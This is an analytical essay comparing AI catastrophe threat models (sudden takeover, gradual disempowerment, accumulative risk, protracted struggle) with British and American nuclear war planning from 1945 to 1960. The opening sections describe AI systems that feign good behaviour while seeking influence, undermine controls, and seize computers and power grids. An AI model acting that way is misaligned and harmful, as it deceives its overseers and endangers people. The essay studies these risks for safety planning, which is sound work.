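# Sudden takeover or long struggle: what nuclear war planning says about AI catastrophe scenarios

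## The question and the three kinds of catastrophe it compares

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently take control of the future from humans. Researchers, companies and governments use them as threat models when designing tests, laws and emergency plans. The scenarios differ a good deal in how the catastrophe unfolds. In one, an AI system behaves well for months, then cuts communications and releases an engineered disease, and by evening nobody can stop it. In another, the system seizes a large share of the world's computers, several power grids and part of an arms industry, then has to fight armies, engineers and rival machines for years, with neither side sure of winning.

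Many of the best-known AI catastrophe scenarios end in about a day. Critics say these scenarios give too much weight to sudden victory and too little to a society's ability to hold out. Nuclear planners had a similar argument early in the Cold War about the first strike, an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to resist or retaliate. Some expected it to decide the war, while others thought a country could survive it, keep fighting and recover.

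### Misalignment, loss of control and decisive advantage

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

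The 2026 report reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Under the 2026 wording, a fight that humans win with ruinous losses counts as loss of control, even if they could see from the start how to win it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that some of the impossible cases would leave people alive but permanently marginal, rather than extinct.

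People can also lose control of AI without a fight. In what the safety report calls active loss of control, AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have control. The report's chapter covers the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both.

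The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. It refers to the size of the lead, not how long it took to build. A sudden decisive takeover happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control in one short move that humans cannot reverse. Those who expect it think AI could become so much more capable than its makers that no defence would help much.

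### Losing without a battle

In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, humans lose influence step by step, without an open conflict. An early version is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted to replace the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. He began with a weakness of machine learning, which is that trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly but badly on goals that take understanding. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their effective control over resources.

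For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures. As the systems grow more complex, machines that pursue measurable targets take over the correcting too, and people no longer steer society. There may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people do get richer for a time. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

Christiano's essay is a founding account of slow failure, but its second part ends with a sudden one. Training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is the best way to get it. They lose this incentive once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and humans quickly lose control. Christiano also conceded that if AI progressed fast enough, the expected outcome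 would look more like the stereotypical sudden takeover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, that need weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't.

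Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice the problem and use one institution to rescue another, the rescue can shift the burden. For example, if the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives it leverage over them. None of this requires an AI system to plot, and each system may be doing just what its owner asked. The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue only from incentives and don't estimate how fast those incentives would act. They list measuring disempowerment among the tasks still to do.

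### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) drew the general distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Decisive risks involve abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Accumulative risks involve smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse. Resilience here means the capacity to absorb an attack or a shutdown, keep essential functions going and recover.

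On the decisive path, the only cause of catastrophe is a misaligned superintelligence. It reaches every important system. More computing power makes it more capable, which helps it get still more computing power and makes it harder for anyone to intervene.

On the accumulative path, different AI systems do local damage in areas such as financial markets, elections and network security. Each disturbance spreads only along certain connections, but the disturbances meet and amplify one another. Meanwhile, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new shock is more likely to add to the instability than to die away. Past some threshold, society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

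Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, criminals use household devices as entry points, and surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer believe anything they are told, so they cannot coordinate a repair, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

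The word "unrecoverable" is the weak point. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak became a global emergency. Trade and production recovered after the pandemic, so although it is good evidence that shocks spread, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Nuclear planners spent years studying whether a badly damaged society could recover, which is a separate question from how far the damage spreads.

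Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap in that neither involves an enemy, but they differ in what happens to the economy and society. Kasirzadeh's path ends in collapse, while the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be booming as people lose their say in it.

### Open struggle as a separate kind

A protracted struggle is an open contest of months or years between humans and AI systems outside their control, whose outcome nobody can predict at the start. It is not a decisive catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense, because society survives the first attack. It is not accumulative either, because an adversary with its own aims does the damage and people know they are under attack. In her 2040 story, the harms come from many systems and many people, and nobody is fighting the AI as such. People in a struggle respond by disconnecting networks, rationing electricity and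 repairing plants, so resilience can rise as well as fall during the contest. Kasirzadeh allows for such a case, noting at the end of the paper that other causal pathways may exist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism, that both gradual accounts show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and that nearly all the feedback in them makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and push back, and a trend can reverse. The criticism is fair, but Jedlička has in mind conflict among people over AI. It supports the claim that people would resist. A protracted struggle also requires that they could hold out against a hostile system more capable than they are, which the criticism does not show.

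They might do so with AI on their own side. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if developers can build AI systems that reliably do what people want, those systems can compete for control as hard as a rogue one can, and the side with more AI systems should prevail, perhaps after wrecking much of the planet. The essay also warns that humans might lose by handing the whole war effort to machines that act at superhuman speed. They could beat the rogue system and then find that their own side no longer needs them, which would be gradual disempowerment caused by a war.

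The three kinds can overlap in other ways too. A sudden takeover attempt that partly succeeds starts a protracted struggle, and years of quiet dependence on AI could decide how that struggle goes. The three kinds still call for different preparations. Backup power stations could matter a great deal in a long struggle, but they are no help if a sudden takeover has already killed the people they would serve, and they do little for people whose government has stopped listening to them.

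### What "overweight" can mean

The claim that AI threat models overweight sudden takeover can mean that people assign it too high a probability, give it too much attention, or devote too large a share of preparation to it. People who argue about the claim often switch between these meanings.

The most direct evidence on probability dates from August 2020, when 75 AI safety and governance researchers gave the answers reported in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five scenarios: a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, the scenarios in the two halves of Christiano's essay, a war between humans that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse.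 The median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

Those researchers, then, did not treat sudden takeover as the main danger, and 69% of them had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. They were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey did not list a protracted struggle between humans and AI as a separate option. It also could not have captured a struggle that humanity survives, because every question assumed that an existential catastrophe had happened. Newer figures are scarce, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

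The same evidence gives stronger support to the charge about attention. The survey's organisers pointed out that the world-domination scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents rated it about equally likely. But that describes one research community in 2020. Among AI experts more broadly, concern is spread thinly over many risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%.

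Deciding what to prepare for is different, because it depends on how much good the next unit of effort does. To use invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of being lost to sudden takeover and a 4% chance of losing a protracted struggle. Suppose also that a certain budget would cut the chance of sudden takeover from 10% to 9.9%, while the same money spent on spare grid equipment and offline records would cut the chance of losing a struggle from 4% to 3.6%. The second option removes four times as much risk, so someone who believed these figures would want to move money from preventing sudden takeover to preparing for a struggle, even though they thought sudden takeover was much more likely.

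The reverse position is just as coherent. A person may think the usual estimates for sudden takeover are too high and still defend the spending, because a society can improvise during a long fight but has no time to learn during a takeover that lasts a day.

Someone can accept the attention charge and no other. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways". It argues that AI may advance quickly or stall for years, but if it keeps improving, humans cannot keep pace and power passes to the machines. On this view, a vivid story of sudden takeover is one illustration among many, so showing that the story is unlikely does not weaken the prediction. A critic would need a reason to think that a society that survives the opening phase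 could then stop or contain the system for good.

Nuclear planning is a useful comparison because planners had to divide real budgets between preparing for the opening attack and preparing for whatever followed. That included what the British called broken-backed war, in which fighting continues after nuclear attack has crippled both sides. The planners had never seen such a war, and they wrote down their assumptions about damage, stocks and repair, so readers can check which conclusions depended on which premises. Where nuclear war belongs in Kasirzadeh's scheme is debatable. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses it as the model of a decisive risk, because a few people with central control of the weapons could cause human extinction. Kasirzadeh, however, compares the steady build-up of arsenals to accumulative risk.

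## British and American plans for a long war after an atomic exchange, 1945 to 1955

For about ten years after Hiroshima, American and British planners disagreed about whether atomic bombs alone could end a war between great powers. Those who thought the bombs could not had to plan for the fighting that would follow an atomic exchange. In 1952 the British chiefs of staff made one such plan part of national strategy, but within three years the plan looked hopeless.

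### How many bombs would it take?

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) made an early case that the bomb had overturned military planning. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, edited the book and wrote its chapters on the weapon and on military policy. He wrote that the military establishment had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He granted that ordinary bombs could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but the atomic bomb cut the time needed from years to days. He expected an attacker to open with hundreds of bombs, more likely thousands, and a country that shot down nine in ten of the attacking aircraft would still lose its cities. If the victim could hit back, he argued, no victory would be worth the damage to the winner, which would be worse than any defeated country had ever suffered.

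Brodie did not rule out fighting on after such an attack, but the armed forces would have to do it with men already mobilised and weapons already stored, preferably in caves far from any city. He complained that American generals were still planning to start with small forces and then expand them enormously, as the United States had done in the Second World War. He was especially doubtful about navies, because a fleet protects the shipping that supplies a country's industry. A country that had lost its industry "might have small use for a fleet", even if no bomb hit a ship.

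The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, reached a very different view in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published that year. During the war he had pioneered operational research, the use of scientific methods to study military operations, and he started from what bombing had actually achieved. Torrey, in *Letter on Blackett's Book*, which *Physics Today* printed in April 1949, quoted the calculation:

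- The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany "without decisive result". German war production kept rising until the summer of 1944.
- About 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage, which makes each one worth some 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs.
- The number needed for a decisive result grows with a country's area and population. The Soviet Union was so much larger than Germany that the number would run into thousands.

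Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*, reports that Blackett used a lower figure of 2,000 tons for the atomic bomb of the time. At that rate, it would have taken 650 atomic bombs to do the damage done to Germany. Fowler, himself a physicist, found it hard to believe that atomic bombing would not be far more effective.

Volta Torrey was well placed to object, because he had helped write the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, from which Blackett took his data. The Survey had concluded that Allied air power was decisive. It found that ten plants made 80% of Germany's aviation fuel, and that the Allies did not attack such plants until May 1944. The German air force used 195,000 tons of fuel that month and only 41,000 tons in November. Torrey argued that far fewer bombs would have been enough if the Allies had attacked a few vital targets early on. A larger country would not necessarily need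 more bombs, he argued, since an elephant is much bigger than a mouse but still has only one heart. He thought the journalist William Laurence's estimate of fifty bombs might be nearer the truth. Laurence had allotted one to each of forty Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people and added ten for the largest cities and the Caucasus oil fields.

Torrey was right that an average over the whole bombing campaign hides how much the choice of target mattered. However, the Survey identified the best targets in hindsight. American planners knew much less about Soviet industry, and Torrey conceded that the German figures might not apply to it. Blackett's average at least reflected what bomber crews had managed with the information they had.

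Part of the quarrel was about what "decisive" meant. *Russia and the Bomb*, a 1948 review in The Spectator, agreed with Blackett that a few bombs would not end a war against a major power unless it was already badly shaken. But it added that the Allies might never have dared to land in Normandy if Germany had been known to have two or three. A weapon can decide a war between equal opponents without being able to conquer a country on its own. Brodie's argument didn't require the bomb to be decisive in either sense, because he was asking how much the winner of a war would suffer, while Blackett was counting the bombs needed to win.

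### The Harmon committee's estimate

In October 1948 the US secretary of defense asked for a joint assessment of what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. Six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, carried it out under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) was based on the current war plan, code-named Trojan, which called for attacks on 70 target areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs.

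The planners estimated that the offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They also estimated that, of the 28 million people in the target cities, up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured. The industrial loss would not be permanent, because the Soviet Union could repair some of it through "recuperative action", the planners' term for restoring production and order after an attack.

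The committee concluded that bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. Bombing would confirm for most citizens what Soviet propaganda said about foreign powers and strengthen their will to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would then slow them down. The committee nevertheless strongly favoured using the bomb early, because it was the only way to do serious damage quickly and would make the rest of the war easier for Allied forces.

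These figures assumed that every bomb reached its target, since estimating how many bombers would get through was outside the committee's remit. That made them optimistic about the offensive, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, thought the committee had understated the damage in another respect. In a draft covering memorandum to Harmon and colleagues' report in July 1949, they noted that chosen industries such as oil would lose much more than the average, and that such rapid destruction should slow recovery "to an indeterminate but considerable extent". They treated the findings on morale as informed opinion, which is fair, as nobody had any experience of a country under atomic attack on that scale.

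### Broken-backed war, step by step

In March 1952 a British air defence committee, made up of officers from all three services, considered what would happen if atomic bombs hit the country's main cities and factories. It concluded that even with the industrial centre of the country "completely laid waste", Britain could stay in the war as long as its ports were intact and American supplies were coming through them. Wheeler (1988) reports this in *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee*, a thesis based on government files.

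A few weeks later the chiefs of staff spent five days at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, rethinking British strategy. Sir John Slessor led the air force, Sir William Slim the army and Sir Rhoderick McGrigor the navy. The government wanted to cut defence spending, and the chiefs' Global Strategy Paper of 1952 made the threat of atomic retaliation the centre of British defence. At McGrigor's insistence, it also allowed for a broken-backed war in case the threat failed. Such a war would unfold roughly as follows.

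1. **The exchange.** For a few intense weeks, both sides attack each other's bases, factories and supply systems with everything they have.
2. **The collapse in tempo.** Neither side surrenders. With most of the atomic attacks over and the factories in ruins, neither can keep up the pace, and operations shrink to what the surviving forces can manage.
3. **Fighting on with what is left.** The chiefs expected less of a lull at sea than elsewhere, because submarines would still be operating and many mines from the opening weeks would still need sweeping. Armies on land would live off their stocks.
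4. **Recuperation.** For an indefinite period, both sides "seek to recuperate from the wounds they had sustained" and gather strength for another major effort.
5. **The decision.** Whichever side recovers first can mount that effort and win.

For the navy, this meant convoy escorts and, above all, minesweepers. If the Soviets destroyed the big ports, food and raw materials would have to come through smaller ones, so the chiefs recommended more vessels to clear mines from their approaches. Worry about ports also shaped Britain's first atomic test, in October 1952. Scientists set off the bomb inside the hull of a warship, HMS Plym, to learn what an atomic explosion in a harbour would do.

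A long war also requires reserves of trained men to replace the losses of the first weeks, and large stockpiles, because little new equipment would arrive until production recovered. Brodie had drawn the same conclusion about stockpiles in 1946. But he thought a fleet would have little purpose once its country's industry was gone, while McGrigor thought the fleet would keep the country alive. They differed mostly because Brodie imagined a country that had lost its own factories, while the British were counting on American ones. That was reasonable in 1952, but when Slessor took the new strategy to Washington that summer, American officials warned that by 1954 the Soviets would have enough bombs for an effective surprise attack on American industry.

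Accounts differ on where the phrase "broken-backed" first appeared, because the 1952 Global Strategy Paper was secret and the later Defence White Paper was public. Wheeler shows that the 1952 paper contained both the idea and the words, quoting it through the naval historian Eric Grove because the original was still closed. The White Paper publicised the phrase nearly two years later, on 18 February 1954. According to *Pattern of New War* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the White Paper described a world war that would open with mass atomic bombing and leave both sides "broken-backed". The idea is older than the phrase, since US Navy planners in the late 1940s already assumed that a long conventional war would follow the first nuclear exchange.

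### Did the navy want a long war for its budget?

Years later, Slessor said that neither he nor Slim had ever believed in broken-backed war, but "we had to put it in for the sake of little Rhoddy McGrigor". He explained that without it there was no case for a large navy. *The Global Strategy Paper*, a page from a FutureLearn online history course, gives the same explanation, drawing on an interview with Sebastian Cox, the head of the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch.

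Both witnesses come from the air force, which had just as much to gain from plans for a short war. Pyke, in *Air Marshal Sir John Slessor*, describes how Slessor spent his three years as head of the air force pressing ministers to pay for a new force of jet bombers, which he feared the Treasury would cancel. If bombers would decide a war in its first weeks, they were the obvious thing to buy. The secretary of state for air recognised that his service would benefit if ministers strictly followed the logic of the new strategy.

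Wheeler accepts that rivalry between the services got the passage into the paper, but he doesn't think McGrigor was being cynical. A career at sea had convinced McGrigor that the airmen exaggerated, just as Slessor's career had convinced him that bombers would decide a war. In a private letter of June 1953, McGrigor admitted that a service chief was bound to be "somewhat biased towards one's own service". The best evidence that the long war was more than a case for the navy's budget is that the committee that argued for keeping the ports open had members from all three services.

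The chiefs included broken-backed war in their strategy but budgeted hardly any money for it, which suggests they were not strongly committed to the idea. The strategy paper directed preparations mainly at the first few weeks, with "little provision being made for more long term requirements". The navy cut its planned new frigates for 1956 by 40% and its front-line aircraft by 25%.

In June 1953 ministers tried to remove preparation for a long war from the strategy too. Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, persuaded the prime minister, Winston Churchill, that Britain should keep only forces that would matter in the first six weeks of a war. Ministers reasoned that Britain might rely on American bombers "to break the Russian will to fight" within that time. The day after Sandys persuaded Churchill, the defence minister told the chiefs of staff to find £308 million of savings in the programme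 for 1955–56. Ministers had not consulted the chiefs about the change.

Harmon and colleagues had judged that bombing alone could not achieve this effect. The American force had grown since 1949, so the ministers may have been right by then, but Wheeler describes the need for savings as driving their decision and gives no new estimate to support it. McGrigor protested that he had never agreed to it. He proposed instead treating the six weeks as the period of the main atomic attacks, which Britain had to survive to take part in the broken-backed war and final victory afterwards.

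### The hydrogen bomb and the Strath report

Everyone in this dispute was thinking of fission bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Brodie had considered the effects of much more powerful bombs. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys 100 times the area. He thought an enormous increase in power was conceivable but unlikely, "either soon or later".

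In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. *Addendum to Eisenhower's New Look*, in the Claremont Review of Books, gives its reported yield as 10 to 12 megatons, roughly 500 to 1,000 times that of the bombs used on Japan. On 17 February 1954 an American congressman, Sterling Cole, revealed that the device had all but obliterated an atoll, and Churchill was deeply affected. The next day the White Paper introduced the British public to broken-backed war.

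By then the United States, Britain's main ally, was no longer planning for such a war. In 1952 President Truman's officials had thought the British were relying too much on the bomb. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the British that the bomb would not affect alliance strategy that much until 1956. Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, and his New Look policy relied on nuclear striking power to hold down the cost of other forces. FutureLearn describes the policy as a complete rejection of broken-backed war. This was a serious problem for Britain's plan, which depended on American factories and on convoys across the Atlantic.

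In the winter of 1954–55 a group of experts under William Strath, a senior official in charge of war plans, studied what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. They reported to the Cabinet's Home Defence Committee in March 1955. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall 2026) quotes the report from the committee's files. Strath's group assumed that the Soviet Union would drop ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each, mainly on large population centres. They estimated that an attack without warning would kill 12 million people and seriously injure or disable another 4 million, together nearly a third of the population.

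Strath's group paid particular attention to fallout, the radioactive dust that a hydrogen bomb throws up and the wind carries. Fallout from one bomb could endanger life for 100 to 200 miles, so almost nowhere in Britain would be free of the risk. People would have to stay in shelters for about a week with the food and water they had stored, but the government could not afford shelters for everyone. In the worst areas "the household would become the unit of survival", and civil control might collapse for a time. The group thought it very doubtful that Britain could carry on a war after an all-out attack.

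This undid the reasoning of 1952. Cranes and quays might survive, but a port also needs dockers, railwaymen and some authority to direct them, and those people would be dead, in shelters or looking after their families. The navy went on arguing for a long war for a few more years. Ships at sea might well have outlasted the cities, but it was no longer clear that a functioning country would remain for them to supply.

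Measured by blast alone, the attack Strath assumed was about as heavy as the bombing that Germany endured for years while its war production rose. Each of the ten bombs had a yield of ten megatons, 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. By the cube-root rule, each would destroy about 63 times the area, so the ten together match about 630 Nagasaki bombs. Blackett equated one Nagasaki bomb with 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, which brings the total to about 1.26 million tons, almost the same as the total dropped on Germany.

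The calculation is crude, since a very large bomb wastes much of its force on open country, but it suggests that tonnage was the wrong thing to measure. Germany had years to adapt and no fallout, while Britain, a smaller country, would have taken the same weight of attack almost at once. Brodie was wrong about how powerful bombs would become, but he was right to stress time over violence. Ten bombs was also a modest assumption, given that the enemy's stock was growing.

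Blackett and the Harmon committee had made reasonable estimates for a limited number of fission bombs, and the committee noted that a different number would require a new evaluation. Broken-backed war depended on similar conditions, including safe American factories and survivors who could get to work, and few of its supporters said how soon those conditions might lapse. The 1949 estimate was out of date by 1955, which matters for judging whether societies could outlast AI systems that are also improving quickly. Strath's conclusion was also open to challenge, and by 1960 Herman Kahn was arguing that a country could prepare for thermonuclear war and recover from it.

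## Herman Kahn's case that a country could survive and recover from thermonuclear war

Strath's group had studied a small, crowded island. Herman Kahn asked a similar question about the United States in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and reached a more hopeful answer. Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The book grew out of his lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, as Wohlstetter notes in *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's work.

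Kahn drew on a study he had led at RAND, *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), which dealt with shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery. Its sponsors hoped that civil defence could give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving a nuclear war as a nation and give its leaders more freedom of action in peacetime foreign policy. About 20 specialists worked on the study for an average of four months each, a small effort for such a large subject.

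In June 1959 Kahn summarised the results for Congress in hearings that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published as *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He said that a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but that it would have limits, which might depend sharply on the measures a country had taken beforehand. He thought that for the next 10 or 15 years, a feasible mix of military and civil defences could preserve something reasonably like pre-war American society.

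### Degrees of disaster

Kahn thought that the possible outcomes of a thermonuclear war varied enormously and that a government ought to care about the difference between them. He complained that most people, including most experts, saw only one outcome, the end of history, which would leave nothing to prepare for. A table in *On Thermonuclear War*, headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states", lists deaths and the time the economy would need to recuperate. The last column, added here, gives the deaths as a share of the 1960 population of about 180 million.

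| Dead | Years of economic recuperation | Share of Americans killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 1% |
| 5 million | 2 | 3% |
| 10 million | 5 | 6% |
| 20 million | 10 | 11% |
| 40 million | 20 | 22% |
| 80 million | 50 | 44% |
| 160 million | 100 | 89% |

Below the table, Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He argued that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives, although there would be much more human tragedy.

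In the table, recuperation takes about one year for every two million dead, and slightly longer in the last two rows, which suggests a rule of thumb. Deaths also stand in for overall destruction, because an economy's recovery depends on its remaining factories, transport and skills as well as on the number of dead. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post that defends him, argues from the hundredfold range in recovery times that cities should be kept out of a nuclear war, since damage to them accounts for most of the difference. The bottom row is little more than a guess, since Kahn told Congress that effects nobody had studied were certain to matter in a very large attack.

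### Eight stages, and no room for failure

A death toll covers only the opening of the problem. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), a paper that overlaps with the book, Kahn divided a thermonuclear war into stages that a country would have to get through:

1. the programmes of deterrence and defence it adopts before the war
2. the attack itself, and how well those defences work
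3. the acute danger from fallout
4. survival and patching up, which he expected to take from about three months to two years
5. keeping the economy going, so that production does not stall once stocks run out
6. long-term recuperation
7. the medical problems of the post-war years
8. genetic damage to later generations

A catastrophic failure at any stage makes success at the others nearly worthless. Families who come safely out of a shelter can still starve the following winter. As a hypothetical example, if a country had an independent 90% chance of getting through each of the eight stages, it would have only a 43% chance of getting through them all. Kahn therefore wanted to spread money over many problems, even if some of it was wasted, so that one neglected problem would not undo the work on the others.

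Kahn gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy an example. Strontium-90, a radioactive fission product, passes from fallout into grass, milk and finally bone, where it can cause cancer. Kahn proposed that after a large attack, when peacetime safety standards might seem to rule out American farming, food should instead be sorted into four grades. Children and pregnant women would get grade A, the cleanest. Anyone could buy grade B, with about ten times the contamination of grade A, at a high price, or grade C, with about a hundred times, at a low price. Grade D, with ten times the contamination of grade C, would go only to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before bone cancer could develop.

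Kahn estimated that grade C would cost an adult less than a year of life expectancy. He noted that nobody had traced a bone cancer to less than 20 microcuries of radioactive material in the bone, and grade C would result in about half that amount. But he accepted that smaller amounts would cause some cancers across a population.

The scheme also depended on people being willing to eat the food. A senior official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked Kahn how much more grade B would cost than grade C. Kahn guessed five or ten cents a quart, but the official thought it would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that if people refused mildly contaminated food, recovery would be slow, because the country would put its energy into finding clean food instead of rebuilding.

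He was also frank about how much luck was involved. Before weapons tests provided real measurements, scientists would have overestimated the strontium reaching human bone by a factor of about ten. A cautious planner would have added another factor of ten for safety and concluded that the country would have to give up agriculture. Kahn said that no law of nature guarantees that people can get through a nuclear war. He thought only data and calculation could show that they can, and he acknowledged that theories, like bridges, sometimes fail.

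### The A country and the B country

In the best-known part of his recovery argument, Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of smaller towns and rural areas. In 1959, the B country had more than 100 million of the roughly 177 million Americans and a great deal of the nation's wealth. Kahn argued that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could survive and rebuild it in about ten years.

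This was his answer to people who compared a society to a body, which dies when it loses a vital organ. He pointed out that many experts before 1914 had thought the same way about foreign trade. They wrongly expected any major war to be short, because they thought nations that depended on trade would collapse without it.

Each of his main numbers holds only on certain conditions:

- **Ten years to rebuild the A country.** The government has evacuated the big cities before the attack, and the attack does no damage anywhere else. Kahn told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his team had "no faith in that calculation", because nobody knew how to make it. It might be too hopeful or too gloomy.
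- **Half of pre-war output within the first year.** Military and civil defences have together protected enough factories and equipment to make this possible.
- **Five to fifteen years to regain pre-war output.** The country has taken "reasonable measures" in advance. On the same condition, output per person would probably not fall below the level of the 1930s, except perhaps in the first year.

Under the first condition, rebuilding takes ten years even though nobody in the cities dies. The table also lists ten years for a war that kills 20 million people, so the two figures can't come from the same worked-out model.

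More seriously, the team had studied each kind of damage separately. They believed the country could cope with fallout, rebuild its cities, or mourn a third of its population and carry on, provided it faced only one of these. They had not examined what would happen if it faced all three at once, along with huge fires and damage to plants and animals. Kahn held "moderately strongly" that such combinations would not be crucial in an attack of the size the hearings assumed.

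That attack came to about 1,450 megatons, more than fourteen times as much as Strath had assumed for Britain. But it fell on a country more than thirty times as large, so each square mile received less than half as much explosive power. This partly explains why two groups using similar physics reached such different conclusions. Fallout from a few bombs could reach most of Britain, so it had almost no B country.

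Kahn's historical evidence was the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. The country lost about a tenth of its people and, by its own account, a third of its wealth, yet Kahn said it had recovered by 1951. This shows that a country can suffer enormous losses and grow again under a government determined to rebuild. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear attack because, as with Germany's wartime production, the damage came slowly and without fallout. The Soviet Union also had factories beyond the invaders' reach and allies who sent supplies.

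### What preparation would buy

Kahn's practical proposal was modest. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), he asked the government for about $500 million. The version he gave Congress divided the money as follows:

- $150 million to find existing buildings that gave some protection from fallout and stock them with radios, buckets and perhaps candy bars
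- $100 million for radiation meters, so that people would know when they could leave shelter and where they could work
- $75 million for evacuation, damage control and decontamination, including the training of 200,000 part-time reservists
- $75 million for research on shelters, from cheap fallout shelters to systems costing $200 billion
- $100 million for other research, planning, prototypes and public education

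Kahn thought that inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. If war came and they saved 20 million, the whole programme would cost $25 per life saved. He admitted that the sums were "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments", but he thought them too small, compared with what was at stake, to need much justification. For comparison, developing one type of interceptor aircraft cost $100 million to $200 million.

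Kahn argued that larger programmes would protect more people. He had high confidence that moderate civil defence and reasonable military defences would protect half the population against an all-out surprise attack in the 1960s, medium confidence that they would protect another quarter, and low confidence that they would protect the rest.

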